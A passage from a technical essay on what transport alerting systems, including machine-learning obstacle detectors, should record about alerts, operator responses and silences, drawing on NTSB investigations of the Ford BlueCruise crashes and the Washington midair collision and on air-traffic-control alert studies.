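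Many systems give each detection a confidence score and alert only when the score reaches a threshold. The threshold needs its own field because an operating company may be able to raise it without installing new software, perhaps to reduce false alerts. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a hazard only if somebody has checked that about 80% of detections with that score are real. A conventional system usually has no score, so its record should give the measured value, such as the temperature of an axle bearing, and the limit that triggers an alert.

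A log of the commands sent to a buzzer doesn't show whether the buzzer worked. Confirming that an alert appeared requires a return signal from the screen or loudspeaker, or a separate sensor that detects the light or sound. Even this confirms only that the operator could have noticed the alert.

The record should give the reason the alert ended, chosen from a fixed list: the sensors no longer detected the hazard, the operator acknowledged the alert, a more urgent alert replaced it, a time limit expired, or the system failed. Otherwise an alert that the operator acknowledged would look the same in the record as one that stopped because the sensors no longer detected the hazard.

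### A sample record

This invented record comes from a train whose obstacle detector uses machine learning to recognise objects in camera images.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Reference** | OBS-000417, linked to driver-response record DR-000417 |
| **Train and location** | Unit 31, northbound line, kilometre 41.380, 126 km/h |
| **Time of detection** | 14 March 2027, 06:42:17.350 UTC, object about 640 metres ahead |
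| **Time of presentation** | 06:42:18.330 UTC (light) |
| **Clock** | Last synchronised at 06:40:00 UTC, error below 10 milliseconds |
| **Software version** | Detector 4.2.1, trained model M-19, settings file S-07 |
| **Threshold in force** | 0.70 or more in eight consecutive images, at ten images a second |
| **Sensor inputs** | Front camera, 06:42:02 to 06:42:40, file C-88213, with digital fingerprint |
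| **Confidence score** | 0.72, 0.74, 0.73, 0.77, 0.78, 0.80, 0.79, 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| **Type and severity shown** | "Obstacle on track", level 2 of 3 |
| **Channel** | Red light and two-tone alarm |
| **Confirmation of display** | Light: yes. Alarm: no signal from the loudspeaker |
| **End time and reason** | 06:42:29.900 UTC, no object detected for one second |
| **Hazard present** | Not yet checked |

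The train covered about 34 metres in the 0.98 seconds between detection and presentation. Most of the delay, 0.7 seconds, comes from the rule that eight images in a row must reach the threshold, which is meant to prevent false alerts. With enough records like this one, the company could work out whether the rule is worth the lost distance.

The loudspeaker sent no confirmation, so the driver may have had only the light as an alert. The wording "no object detected" is safer than "track clear" because the object may still have been there. The digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from the video file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

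### What two Ford cars recorded

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in which 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph. Both cars were using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Such systems typically use machine learning to interpret camera images, and engineers set the rules for when to warn the driver.

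In San Antonio on 24 February 2024, a Ford hit a Honda and killed its driver. In Philadelphia on 3 March 2024, another Ford hit a Hyundai that had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota, killing the Hyundai and Toyota drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford's driver nor its software braked or steered to avoid the collision. The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash mainly to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and the Philadelphia crash mainly to alcohol and probable phone use.

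Each car had five relevant sources of data:

| Source | What it should keep | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Airbag module** | Speed, braking and steering for 5 seconds before a crash | Recorded | Recorded |
| **Driver-monitoring module** | Gaze for 5 seconds before and 1 second after, with one photograph | Recorded | Recorded |
| **BlueCruise module** | Detected objects, confidence, collision warnings and road images, from 2 seconds before | Nothing | Recorded |
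| **Continuous telematics** | Speed, driving mode and alerts once a second, sent to Ford | Ended 5½ minutes before the crash | Nothing from the trip |
| **Attention telematics** | Changes in gaze and attention alerts, sent to Ford | Alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash | Alert 26 seconds before the crash |

The alerts in the last row told the drivers to look back at the road. BlueCruise shows and sounds this alert after the driver looks away for five seconds. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, it shows a visual alert first and adds the sound three seconds later. Ford's data did not distinguish the two, so the NTSB could only estimate that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Recording the stage of each alert would have narrowed that range.

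That driver told Ford he did not recall any alerts. The evidence that he received two comes from the attention telematics, which Ford collects from a limited number of randomly selected cars. Both crashed cars happened to be among them.

In the last five seconds, the San Antonio driver looked at the road three times, for one second in total. Any glance of at least 0.2 seconds reset the five-second timer. No alert sounded, and the system classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence. It classed the Philadelphia driver as attentive with high confidence, because she was facing the windscreen throughout. The module's one photograph shows her holding a dark object at the top of the steering wheel, probably a phone. Without the photograph, anyone reading the log would have had reason to think she was watching the road.

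The Philadelphia car's software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds before impact. The BlueCruise module recorded the request but not whether the warning appeared. The omission made no difference because nobody could have reacted in time. If the request had come three seconds earlier, investigators would have needed that record to tell whether the driver ignored an alert or never received one. In San Antonio, nobody knows whether the software requested a collision warning, because only the BlueCruise module would have recorded the request, and it was blank.

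### Why a manufacturer may not know about a crash

Under the US Standing General Order, a company has to report a crash only after learning of it. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on a forum that Ford staff monitor. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

Ford received no notice of airbag deployments through the two telematics programmes. The Philadelphia car started an automatic emergency call about two seconds after impact, but the data Ford received about the call did not include whether BlueCruise was on.

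Other manufacturers may have the same problem. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of 83% of its crashes through telematics. Differences in the systems may explain some of the gap, but the NTSB concluded that the database probably does not include all the crashes. NHTSA also cautions in its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* that access to crash data may affect reporting. A manufacturer that collects more data can therefore look more dangerous.

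The US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that manufacturers may claim they need not report crashes because they do not collect the data. It proposes that any manufacturer with the technical means to monitor its cars be required to identify and report crashes. Manufacturers could then no longer avoid reporting by not collecting data, but some cars would still be missed because Ford owners, for example, can opt out of sharing data.

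### What the NTSB asked for, and the replies

In letters of 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to have a telematics system that notifies the manufacturer of reportable crashes. It also asked NHTSA to amend the event data recorder regulation so that these cars record at least:

- whether the system was available
- when it was engaged, and when it refused to activate
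- driver alerts
- faults in automatic emergency braking, forward collision warning, driver monitoring, lane departure prevention, lane centring, partial automation and any other system that needs including

The request lists "driver alerts" as a single item without defining it, so a regulator could meet the request with a yes-or-no entry. That entry would not have settled whether the Philadelphia collision warning appeared. A rule should specify what each alert entry must contain, including the time, type, channel and confirmation that the alert was displayed.

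The NTSB made similar recommendations in 2017, after a fatal crash in Williston, Florida. It has now closed them as "Unacceptable Action". In 2025 NHTSA also dropped a plan to consider adding data on partial automation to event recorders.

The NTSB asked for replies to its 2026 letters within 90 days. The public responses have been brief. NHTSA said it would review the recommendations and had three pending investigations into BlueCruise, according to CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise*. In May, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed a requirement for recorders to keep 20 seconds of pre-crash data instead of five. Manufacturers now have to phase in the change between 2028 and 2031. The rule adds no requirement to record data on alerts or Level 2 systems.

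In a statement quoted in CarPro's *NTSB cites driver inattention in BlueCruise fatal crashes*, Ford promised "serious consideration" of the recommendations and said that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The San Antonio car's BlueCruise module was blank, which complicates that claim. Ford suggested that the module had lost power, but police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, and the NTSB could not establish why the module was blank.

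The NTSB's recommendations to Ford itself concern driver monitoring, emergency braking and speed. Ford can therefore adopt all of them without recording anything more.

### How to store the record

A record of an alert needs more than a summary of the system's output. One second before the Philadelphia impact, the BlueCruise module's data showed no vehicle ahead. An image from the same moment, only 120 by 160 pixels, shows the stopped car about 100 feet away.

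Raw data takes up far more space than text. A camera that produces 5 megabits a second fills about 2.25 gigabytes an hour, whereas the text of the sample record would take a few kilobytes. A reasonable compromise is to keep a summary of every alert and the raw data from a short period around it. The 38 seconds of video in the sample record would take about 24 megabytes. This rule can't select raw data from periods when the system gave no alert, so those periods need a different rule.

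Recording can be continuous or triggered by an event. Ford's driver-monitoring module saves data only when the airbag module activates, the driver brakes suddenly or automatic emergency braking engages, so it would not save an alert that the driver ignored without any of these consequences. The module's five-second recording also missed all three attention alerts, which came 29, 26 and 8 seconds before the San Antonio crash. The 20 seconds of recording that NHTSA requires would have captured only the last one.

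The attention telematics used a better method, adding an entry whenever something changed, such as when an alert began. A log like this takes little space, so it can run continuously.

Longer recordings add to the cost of a vehicle. Suppliers told NHTSA that recording 20 seconds of data may require more memory and larger capacitors, which supply power to save the data if a crash cuts the electricity. Safety campaigners replied that the changes were minor, and NHTSA estimated the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle. The industry association still said that manufacturers might disable some recorders if they had to comply by 2027. They could do this because the US regulation sets requirements for recorders but does not require cars to have one. A transparency standard should set requirements for recorders and also make them mandatory.

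The record should be kept both on and off the vehicle. A crash can damage an on-board recorder or cut its power, while sending the data elsewhere requires a signal and, for private cars, the owner's consent. A railway or bus company can also copy the data whenever a vehicle returns to the depot.

Copies from several devices are useful only if their clocks agree. Police put the Philadelphia crash at 3:20 a.m., but the car's data put it at 3:16. The NTSB had to align the telematics with the driver-monitoring module's clock to determine how many seconds before the crash the alert came.

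Even a two-second clock error can move a case to a different row of the eight-case table. If the brake log runs two seconds behind the alert log, a driver who braked one second after an alert will seem to have braked unprompted. All of an operating company's devices should take the time from the same source, such as satellite navigation signals, and the record should include when the clocks were last synchronised and their likely error. Numbering the entries preserves their order even if somebody later corrects the clock.

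Digital fingerprints can reveal tampering. Each record includes the fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone changes record 40, its new fingerprint will not match the copy in record 41. A person with control of all the files could hide the change by recalculating every later fingerprint. The company can guard against this by sending the latest fingerprint to the regulator every day, so that any rewriting of earlier records creates a mismatch with the regulator's copy. The method cannot show whether the entries were accurate when they were made.

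Locking the data is a separate protection against people who might copy or delete it. A group from the engineering body IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt IEEE standard 1616.1, which uses encrypted keys to lock data. NHTSA declined because the request was outside the scope of its rule, and said the standard was written for higher levels of automation.

Locking the data can also keep investigators from reading it. Ford had to decrypt the data from both crashes with a special tool from the supplier of the driver-monitoring system. Without Ford's help, neither the NTSB nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on. A standard that requires locked data should also require suppliers to give investigators the keys and software to read it.

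### Replaying a machine-learning decision

An outsider can use the sample record to check by hand that all eight scores reached 0.70 and that the system therefore followed its own alerting rule. To check where the scores came from, the outsider would need to run model M-19 on the same images, with the same surrounding software and settings. The images must be exactly as the model received them, because a compressed copy can produce a different score. A detector that tracks objects from one image to the next also needs the earlier images, which is one reason the sample video starts about 15 seconds before the detection.

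If the replay produces the same scores, apart from tiny differences between computers, the record is probably sound. If not, the record may contain the wrong version, or some of the inputs may be missing or altered. The Philadelphia data could not have been tested this way, because the BlueCruise module kept only three small images of the road up to the moment of impact.

Even an exact replay does not explain why the model gave those scores. An investigator can explore this by changing the images, such as by darkening the scene or removing a shadow, and noting which changes bring the score below the threshold.

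An outsider needs access to the system as well as the log. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) reach a similar conclusion about software that carries out tasks by itself. They list activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools the software used. They recommend that developers keep such information for investigators who ask for it.

Getting that access may be difficult. Consumer Reports points out that manufacturers can claim the version of the automation feature is confidential in public crash reports under the US order, so an outsider may not know which model to ask for. A supplier may also refuse to hand over a model that it considers a trade secret. It could instead run the replay on its own premises while the investigator watches, or deposit a copy with an independent laboratory. But if the supplier deletes M-19 when it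 releases M-20, nobody can replay the earlier alerts, so the standard should require suppliers to keep each model for as long as any record refers to it.

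## What to record about the operator's response

The eight cases classify each alert as heeded or not heeded by the operator. Those labels are good enough for counting, but they leave out most of what a company could learn. An air traffic controller who turns both aircraft away after a conflict alert has heeded it, and so has one who asks a pilot a single question and moves on. A controller who does nothing may have missed the alert, or may have dealt with the same two aircraft a minute earlier.

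A useful record separates seven responses:

| Response | Definition | Row in the eight cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Acted before the alert** | The operator began dealing with the hazard before the alert appeared. | Acted unprompted |
| **Acted because of the alert** | The alert prompted the operator to deal with the hazard. | Heeded |
| **Acted inadequately** | The operator responded, but the action was too weak, too slow or aimed at the wrong thing. | Heeded |
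| **Judged the alert wrong** | The operator noticed the alert and decided that there was no hazard. | Not heeded |
| **No action needed** | The hazard was real but had passed by the time the operator could respond. | Not heeded |
| **Did not perceive the alert** | The alert appeared, but the operator did not notice it. | Not heeded |
| **Had no time** | Even a prompt and correct response would have come too late. | Heeded if the operator tried to respond, otherwise not heeded |

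The record should list each action with its time and allow several labels per alert, because a controller may act before the alert sounds and then respond inadequately once it does. Software can determine whether an action came before or after the alert, but a person usually has to judge whether the alert caused it. The software should therefore enter "acted after the alert" and leave the cause open. The list of labels should also include "not known".

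### The tower alert before the Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter collided with a regional jet, American Airlines flight 5342, that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The conflict alert system in the control tower was conventional automation, and it had sounded about 26 seconds earlier, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). As the board's chair, Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress its full analysis, which supplies most of this timeline:

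| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| **About 120** | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot reports it in sight and asks to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agrees. |
| **26** | The conflict alert starts. |
| **20** | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight. |
| **17** | The controller tells them to pass behind it. Somebody in the helicopter presses a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, which blocks most of the instruction. |
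| **After that** | The instructor again reports an aircraft in sight and asks to keep clear by eye. The controller agrees and turns to another airliner. |

The controller replied about six seconds after the alert started. Part of the delay came from finishing an exchange with another helicopter. Six seconds is quick compared with the times in a study Homendy cites, in which experienced tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds, on average, to detect various abnormal events. A log with only two labels would show that he heeded the alert promptly.

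The NTSB found the content of the reply inadequate. FAA rules require controllers who see two aircraft dangerously close to issue a safety alert at once, giving the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, telling the pilot to turn, climb or descend "immediately". The controller's question did not tell the helicopter crew where to look. The NTSB thinks the instructor had probably picked out the wrong aircraft two minutes earlier, from several approaching a different runway, and was still watching that side for traffic. The instruction to pass behind the jet could help the crew only if they knew which jet the controller meant.

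Nobody warned the jet's crew about the helicopter. An inhibit rule also kept the jet's collision avoidance system from issuing climb or descend instructions at that height. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert to either crew could have let them avoid the collision.

The analysis attributes the weak reply largely to workload. One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters. He had 12 aircraft on his frequencies about 90 seconds before the collision, and there were 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes. Asking whether a pilot could see the jet took less thought than working out its direction and distance and choosing a manoeuvre. The controller also expected the helicopter to keep clear, because its crew had promised to. A record of his response therefore needs context, such as how many aircraft he was handling, how long he had been on duty and whether he was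 doing two jobs at once. Software could fill in most of this.

It is less certain whether he acted because of the alert. He recalled noticing the conflict during his normal scan of the traffic, but other parts of the NTSB's analysis describe him as recognising it after the alert started. The description "acted inadequately" fits either account.

Two other people in the tower could have responded. The assistant controller was writing down what the helicopters were doing when she heard the alert. The supervisor did not recall the alert, so he may never have noticed it or may have forgotten it later. The record of a tower alert should include a separate response entry for each person whose job includes acting on it.

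Earlier alerts could be heard behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the previous half hour. One alert can last through several transmissions, so there may have been fewer than 18 alerts. Radar replays of the final 18 minutes show five separate activations. Controllers told investigators that they often got alerts for aircraft that were already flying apart, or that an alert continued after they had dealt with the conflict.

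Three algorithms can trigger the alert. One looks for conflicts in straight flight, one for conflicts involving a manoeuvre, and one for aircraft that are close together. The controller sees and hears the same warning in each case, so he has to work out how urgent it is. The NTSB asked the FAA to make the alert reflect the severity of the conflict. An FAA manager testified that software with different colours or sounds was already available. Until the FAA changes the display, the log should at least record which algorithm triggered the alert, so analysts can see whether controllers respond differently to each kind of conflict.

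### What controllers did about 607 alerts

The NTSB's analysis relies on a study by FAA researchers, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007). The researchers collected alert data and voice recordings from five en-route centres, which control aircraft between airports, and 17 terminal facilities, which control them around airports. They listened to the five minutes before and after each alert and counted any radio or telephone message that addressed the conflict as a response.

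| | En route | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflict alerts with usable recordings** | 231 | 376 |
| **Alerts with no response** | 62% | 44% |
| **Alerts too short for a response to have taken effect** | 31% | 36% |
| **Estimated share of nuisance alerts** | 87% | 81% |

The row on short alerts comes from a slightly different sample. Across both kinds of facility, 311 of the 607 alerts (51%) got no response. Homendy's analysis describes unanswered alerts as "the majority" and gives the 44% figure for terminal facilities, which can confuse a reader who doesn't have the original.

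None of the alerts led to an operational error, which is a failure to keep aircraft the required distance apart. Controllers responded to 394 aircraft, and in 67% of those cases they did so before the alert. When the first response came after the alert, controllers typically took 78 seconds to warn the pilot about the other aircraft and 88 seconds to give an instruction. The researchers concluded that controllers often wait to see how a situation develops.

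They suggested several reasons for the alerts without a response. Some alerts involved military, training or helicopter flights whose paths the controllers had agreed in advance. A controller may have judged that no action was necessary, or a neighbouring controller may have been talking to the aircraft. Some controllers may not have seen or heard the alert. These reasons belong in different rows of the response table, but the recordings did not show which one applied.

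The estimate that 81% of alerts in terminal airspace were nuisances adds the 44% that got no response to 67% of the other 56%, which is about 37%. It counts an alert without a response as a nuisance if nothing went wrong. But the controller may have missed a real conflict, and the aircraft might have passed safely by luck. Some of the "nuisance" alerts may therefore have been useful warnings that nobody noticed.

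The other part of the estimate counts an alert as redundant if the controller had already responded. The Washington alert would have met that condition because the controller had told the helicopter crew about the jet roughly 90 seconds before the alert, close to the study's median of 95 seconds for such early warnings. His later question also resembles what the researchers call "due diligence", in which a controller checks that a pilot still has the traffic in sight. If the aircraft had missed each other, an analyst using this method would have classed the alert as redundant. A record of "acted before the alert" therefore needs a second entry stating whether the action removed the hazard.

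The lack of operational errors across the 1,573 conflict alerts, including those without usable recordings, is also weaker evidence than it looks. When something never happens in *n* independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which here is about one error in 520 alerts. The terminal facilities averaged 26 conflict alerts an hour in the sectors and periods sampled, so an error every 20 hours at such a facility would be consistent with the data.

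The study offers a way to define "had no time". An exchange in which a controller instructs a pilot lasts about 11 seconds on average, and an aircraft configured for landing needs another 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing. A useful alert must therefore come at least 20 seconds before the danger, and probably earlier.

The Washington alert came 26 seconds before the collision, which left the controller only a few seconds to think. By these averages, if he had instructed the jet to manoeuvre when he spoke, it would have been borderline whether the jet could respond in time. But a pilot can start a manoeuvre before finishing the reply, and the helicopter could have turned as well. This slightly favours "acted inadequately" over "had no time". Before it starts collecting records, a company should decide how many seconds count as enough time to act, because staff who choose the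 number after an accident could pick one that suits them.

### Evidence of what the operator did

No single source of evidence can separate all seven responses.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Control inputs** | When and how strongly the operator braked, steered or climbed | The operator may have had another reason, such as braking for a station. |
| **Acknowledgements** | When somebody pressed the button | People also press it from habit or to stop the noise. |
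| **Voice recordings** | What the operator said, and when | They omit gestures and conversations away from the microphone, and the other person may not have heard. |
| **Eye tracking** | Where the operator was looking | People can look at something without noticing it. |
| **Reason code** | Why the operator acted or did nothing | The operator may misremember or choose the least embarrassing answer. |

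Control inputs are the best evidence of how drivers and pilots responded, because both act directly on the vehicle. Controllers and signallers act mainly through speech, switches and keyboards, so their records need to include these actions instead.

Acknowledgements are more useful when recorded alongside other actions. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, put 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant. The logs included the alarms participants acknowledged and silenced, the procedures they opened, and the time they took to act. The researchers distinguished reaction time, which ended when the participant took manual control, from response time, which in one scenario ended with the last adjustment to a valve. They also measured whether the response was adequate by comparing the setting the participant chose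 with the range in the written procedure. A transport company could similarly compare how hard a driver braked with what the rulebook requires.

The times in these simulations run from the start of the fault, so they include any wait before the alarm. A transport record should list that wait separately.

A recording from one end of a radio call may not show what the person at the other end heard. The tower's recording includes the Washington controller's instruction to pass behind the jet, which a helicopter pilot seemed to accept. The helicopter's cockpit recorder shows that the crew never received the instruction in full. Investigators needed both recordings to discover this.

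Allendoerfer and colleagues ran into practical problems with recordings. Controllers sitting together sometimes spoke without the intercom, so those conversations weren't recorded. Facilities kept audio for only 45 days, and some was gone before the researchers asked for it. One tape gained about 10 seconds in an hour because the players ran at different speeds.

Eye tracking gives the most direct evidence that an operator could have seen an alert, but Amazu and colleagues describe wearable trackers as intrusive and poorly suited to daily work. Cameras avoid those problems but can misjudge attention. In Philadelphia, Ford's system classed a driver as attentive while she was probably holding a phone. An operator may also hear an alarm without looking up, so a gaze record can wrongly suggest that they missed it.

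Only the operator can supply the reason for a decision, and the quickest way to collect it is a short list of codes, such as "already acting", "no hazard", "hazard had passed", "did not notice" and "other". At 26 alerts an hour, a code that takes five seconds to enter would take up more than two minutes of a facility's attention every hour, some of it when operators are busiest. It would be better to ask for a reason only when an alert lasted at least 20 seconds and nobody visibly acted, and for a random sample of the rest. Operators should answer after the traffic eases. Their answers will depend partly on whether they expect to be disciplined for them.

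The sample alert record for the train's obstacle detector pointed to a driver-response record, which might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Reference** | DR-000417, linked to alert record OBS-000417 |
| **Actions before the alert** | 06:42:16.900 UTC, power off; 06:42:17.600, horn |
| **Alert presented** | 06:42:18.330 (light) |
| **Acknowledgement** | 06:42:20.100 |
| **Actions after the alert** | 06:42:20.900, brake |
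| **Context** | No radio call in progress, 3 hours 10 minutes on duty |
| **Driver's reason code** | "Already acting", entered at 07:05 |
| **Response** | Acted before the alert |
| **Did the action remove the hazard?** | Not yet reviewed |

The driver sounded the horn a quarter of a second after the software detected the object, but 0.73 seconds before the light came on. A log that used the time of detection would make it look as if the system had prompted the horn. It is less clear whether the light prompted the driver to brake or the driver was about to brake anyway, and the only evidence is the reason code, entered 23 minutes later.

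### Do false alerts teach people to ignore true ones?

In the cry-wolf effect, people who have received many false alerts respond late to true ones or not at all. Laboratory evidence partly supports this. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while a conventional display warned them of nearby traffic. As the researchers made the system more prone to false alerts, the pilots complied less often, and their tracking improved. Ignoring poor alerts freed some attention for the tracking task, so lower compliance is not always harmful.

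Other industries report far higher rates of useless alerts. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites research in which 85% to 99.4% of hospital alarms were invalid, and says the resulting cry-wolf effect measurably slows staff responses to real events. It also cites a security company's figures for teams that watch for computer intrusions. These teams get an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them, and say 83% are false. Some alerts go unanswered because staff lack time, and others because staff don't trust them. These problems need different remedies, so a record that marks all unanswered alerts as ignored would be of little help.

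The best field evidence from transport does not show that frequent false alerts weaken responses to true ones. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. They determined whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long that took, and whether the aircraft came too close. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false, but facilities with higher rates of false alerts did not have more missing or delayed responses to true ones, or more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert.

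This is good reason to doubt that a cry-wolf effect is inevitable. Controllers can check an alert on their radar screen, and they look for conflicts without waiting for an alert. But the comparison covers only five facilities, so one with unusually busy airspace or experienced staff could hide a trend. The method also cannot show whether an aircraft turned because of the alert or for some other reason.

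The 47% from Wickens and colleagues includes only false alerts, while the earlier estimate of 81% to 87% from Allendoerfer and colleagues also includes alerts about real conflicts that controllers already knew about. The 2007 study also cites research from other fields suggesting that professionals do better without an alerting system if it is less than 70% reliable. Only 53% of the alerts in the 2009 study were true, yet the controllers showed no sign of harm from them, so a standard should not adopt 70% as a universal minimum.

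When almost every alert is false, a company can't measure from ordinary operations how reliably its operators respond to true ones. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) covers 11 months of conflict alerts in West African airspace. Experts judged 313 of 315 to be false, or 99.4% (the paper prints 99.9%). One cause was mismatched position data from different sensors. Two true alerts are too few to calculate how reliably controllers respond to them. A company in that position would have to test its staff in a simulator and fix the sensors.

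The Washington evidence doesn't settle the matter either. NTSB investigator Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, listed desensitisation as a concern because conflict alerts were so common at the tower. But the controller replied in six seconds, so he had not stopped listening. If earlier alerts affected him, they may have made this one seem less urgent, which his response time would not show. To study that, a company could record how many false and nuisance alerts each operator received in the hour before a true one, and compare how adequate the responses were as well as how fast.

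The opposite problem is over-trust. People who rely on a system that is usually right may stop checking for themselves, especially when they have several tasks. Studies of AI advice have a way of measuring both problems at once. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) concerns a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. Its researchers logged each operator's decision before and after they saw the AI's interface, and then looked at the cases where person and AI disagreed. Two rates describe how well people handled the disagreements:

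- good advice accepted = cases in which the person switched to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right
- bad advice resisted = cases in which the person kept a correct answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong

Suppose operators switch to the AI's answer in 36 of 40 cases where it could have corrected them, but keep their own answer in only 5 of 20 cases where the AI was mistaken. They accept 90% of the good advice and resist only 25% of the bad, which is a sign of over-trust. Operators who accepted 25% and resisted 90% would be trusting the system too little. A single agreement rate would not show whether operators agreed with the AI at the right times.

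Train drivers in service do not state a decision before each alert, so an operating company can use these formulas directly only in a simulator. The nearest substitutes in service are the share of true alerts on which operators acted, the share of false alerts they dismissed, and how often they acted without an alert. If operators act without an alert less often after a company installs a new detector, this could be an early sign of over-trust, provided that hazards have not become rarer.

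Asking operators whether they trust the system is not enough. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites research in which a detector's mistakes made people perform worse without reducing their trust in it. It also questions whether earlier findings that false alarms do more damage than misses apply to trains. Many of those experiments used objects that were hard to see, and one study found that false alarms and misses had similar effects on trust when the mistakes were obvious. On a railway, a false alarm may cause only an unnecessary stop, while a miss can kill somebody, so people may judge misses more harshly.

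The design of Amazu and colleagues' experiment is a useful model for testing an AI system before buying it. They divided participants into four groups of 23. The first had a basic alarm system, the second had one that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of this plus AI decision support. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the AI, because they differ only in whether they had it. Comparing the first and last would also include the effects of better alarms and procedures. Many companies introduce such changes together and could not separate their effects afterwards.

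### Judging a response after the outcome is known

People who know that an accident followed tend to judge the operator's decision more harshly, which psychologists call outcome bias. A related error, hindsight bias, makes the accident seem easier to foresee than it was. Drawing on the safety researchers Nancy Leveson and Sidney Dekker, Dobbe (2022) describes in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* how accident investigators tend to focus on what the operator did wrong rather than on what made sense in the circumstances. Leveson recommends changing the environment in which operators make errors.

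Accounts of the Washington collision differ in this way. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a Senate committee in May 2026 that there had been "controller errors" as well as staffing and technology problems, according to WTOP News' *How long will it take to make DC skies safer?* (2026). In response to a lawsuit, the US government said the helicopter crew and the controllers had contributed to the crash. The NTSB listed the placement of the helicopter route first among the causes. The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say* quotes board member Michael Graham as saying that any individual shortcomings were "set up for failure by the systems around them".

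The NTSB still listed the missing safety alerts in its summary of the probable cause, but traced them to workload and to the lack of any process for assessing risk during a shift. A record should include both the controller's words and the conditions behind them, so that readers can learn why the reply was poor and which reply would have worked.

Outcome bias also makes ignoring an alert look wise when nothing happens, even if the operator never noticed the alert. The 2007 study built this bias into its method by treating unanswered alerts without an error as nuisances. Over several years, a company that does the same will collect hundreds of apparently correct dismissals and may conclude that its staff can safely ignore the alert.

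A company can reduce both biases by having reviewers label the response before they learn the outcome. They would see the recordings up to a fixed point, such as 15 seconds after the alert, and decide what the operator could have known, whether the action was adequate, and what they would have done. The company should mix alerts that preceded accidents with many that did not, so that reviewers cannot assume an accident followed. Two reviewers should label each response separately, and the company should record how often they disagree.

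Blind review will not work for a famous accident, because every reviewer would recognise the recording. Instead, the company can look for earlier alerts with similar traffic and a similar reply, and ask reviewers to judge those blind. If they consider the same reply acceptable whenever the aircraft missed each other, the rules or the training need attention as well as the operator.

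## What to record when the system stays silent

An alert log shows the same empty hour whether the detector was watching a clear track, missed a fallen tree or was switched off. To tell these cases apart, the operating company has to decide beforehand what the system should record while it is not alerting anyone.

| Reason for the silence | Trace it leaves | What a standard should require |
|---|---|---|
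| **Nothing was there** | Normal readings from a working system | Regular entries showing that the system was on and its sensors worked |
| **The system did not sense the hazard** | Often nothing in its own log, though there may be a fault entry or evidence elsewhere | The same regular entries, plus a list of hazards, places and conditions that the system does not cover |
| **The reading fell short of the threshold** | A score or measurement that triggered nothing | Scores and readings just short of the threshold, with the threshold in force |
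| **An inhibit rule suppressed the alert** | An entry only if the designers provided for one | Every suppressed alert, with the rule and the conditions that set it off |

If there was no hazard, the silence was correct. In every other row the system missed a hazard, even where its designers intended the silence. The reason for the silence matters because it determines the remedy. A dirty camera needs cleaning, while a badly chosen inhibit rule needs a decision by engineers and possibly a regulator.

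### Was the system working?

The simplest evidence that a silent system is working is a health entry at fixed intervals, for example once a minute, that records the state of each sensor and the result of the last self-test. If the entries stop, the system has probably stopped too. Without them, a company may count the hours of an outage as hours in which the system found nothing wrong.

On 28 October 2026, after an outage, a high-speed train ran into the back of another standing on the line near Urda, in central Spain. La Voz de Galicia's *Nueve gráficos que explican el accidente ferroviario en Toledo* (2026) describes the investigators' first hypotheses. The infrastructure manager, Adif, received a report of a signalling fault at 8:30. From then on, the train protection system, which supervises trains continuously and can brake them automatically, was off. The trains collided at 8:54.

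During those 24 minutes, the protection system's silence gave no information about danger. The control centre reportedly still authorised the moving train to run normally. A health record should therefore include who learned of the outage, when, and which substitute rules came into force.

### Readings just short of the threshold

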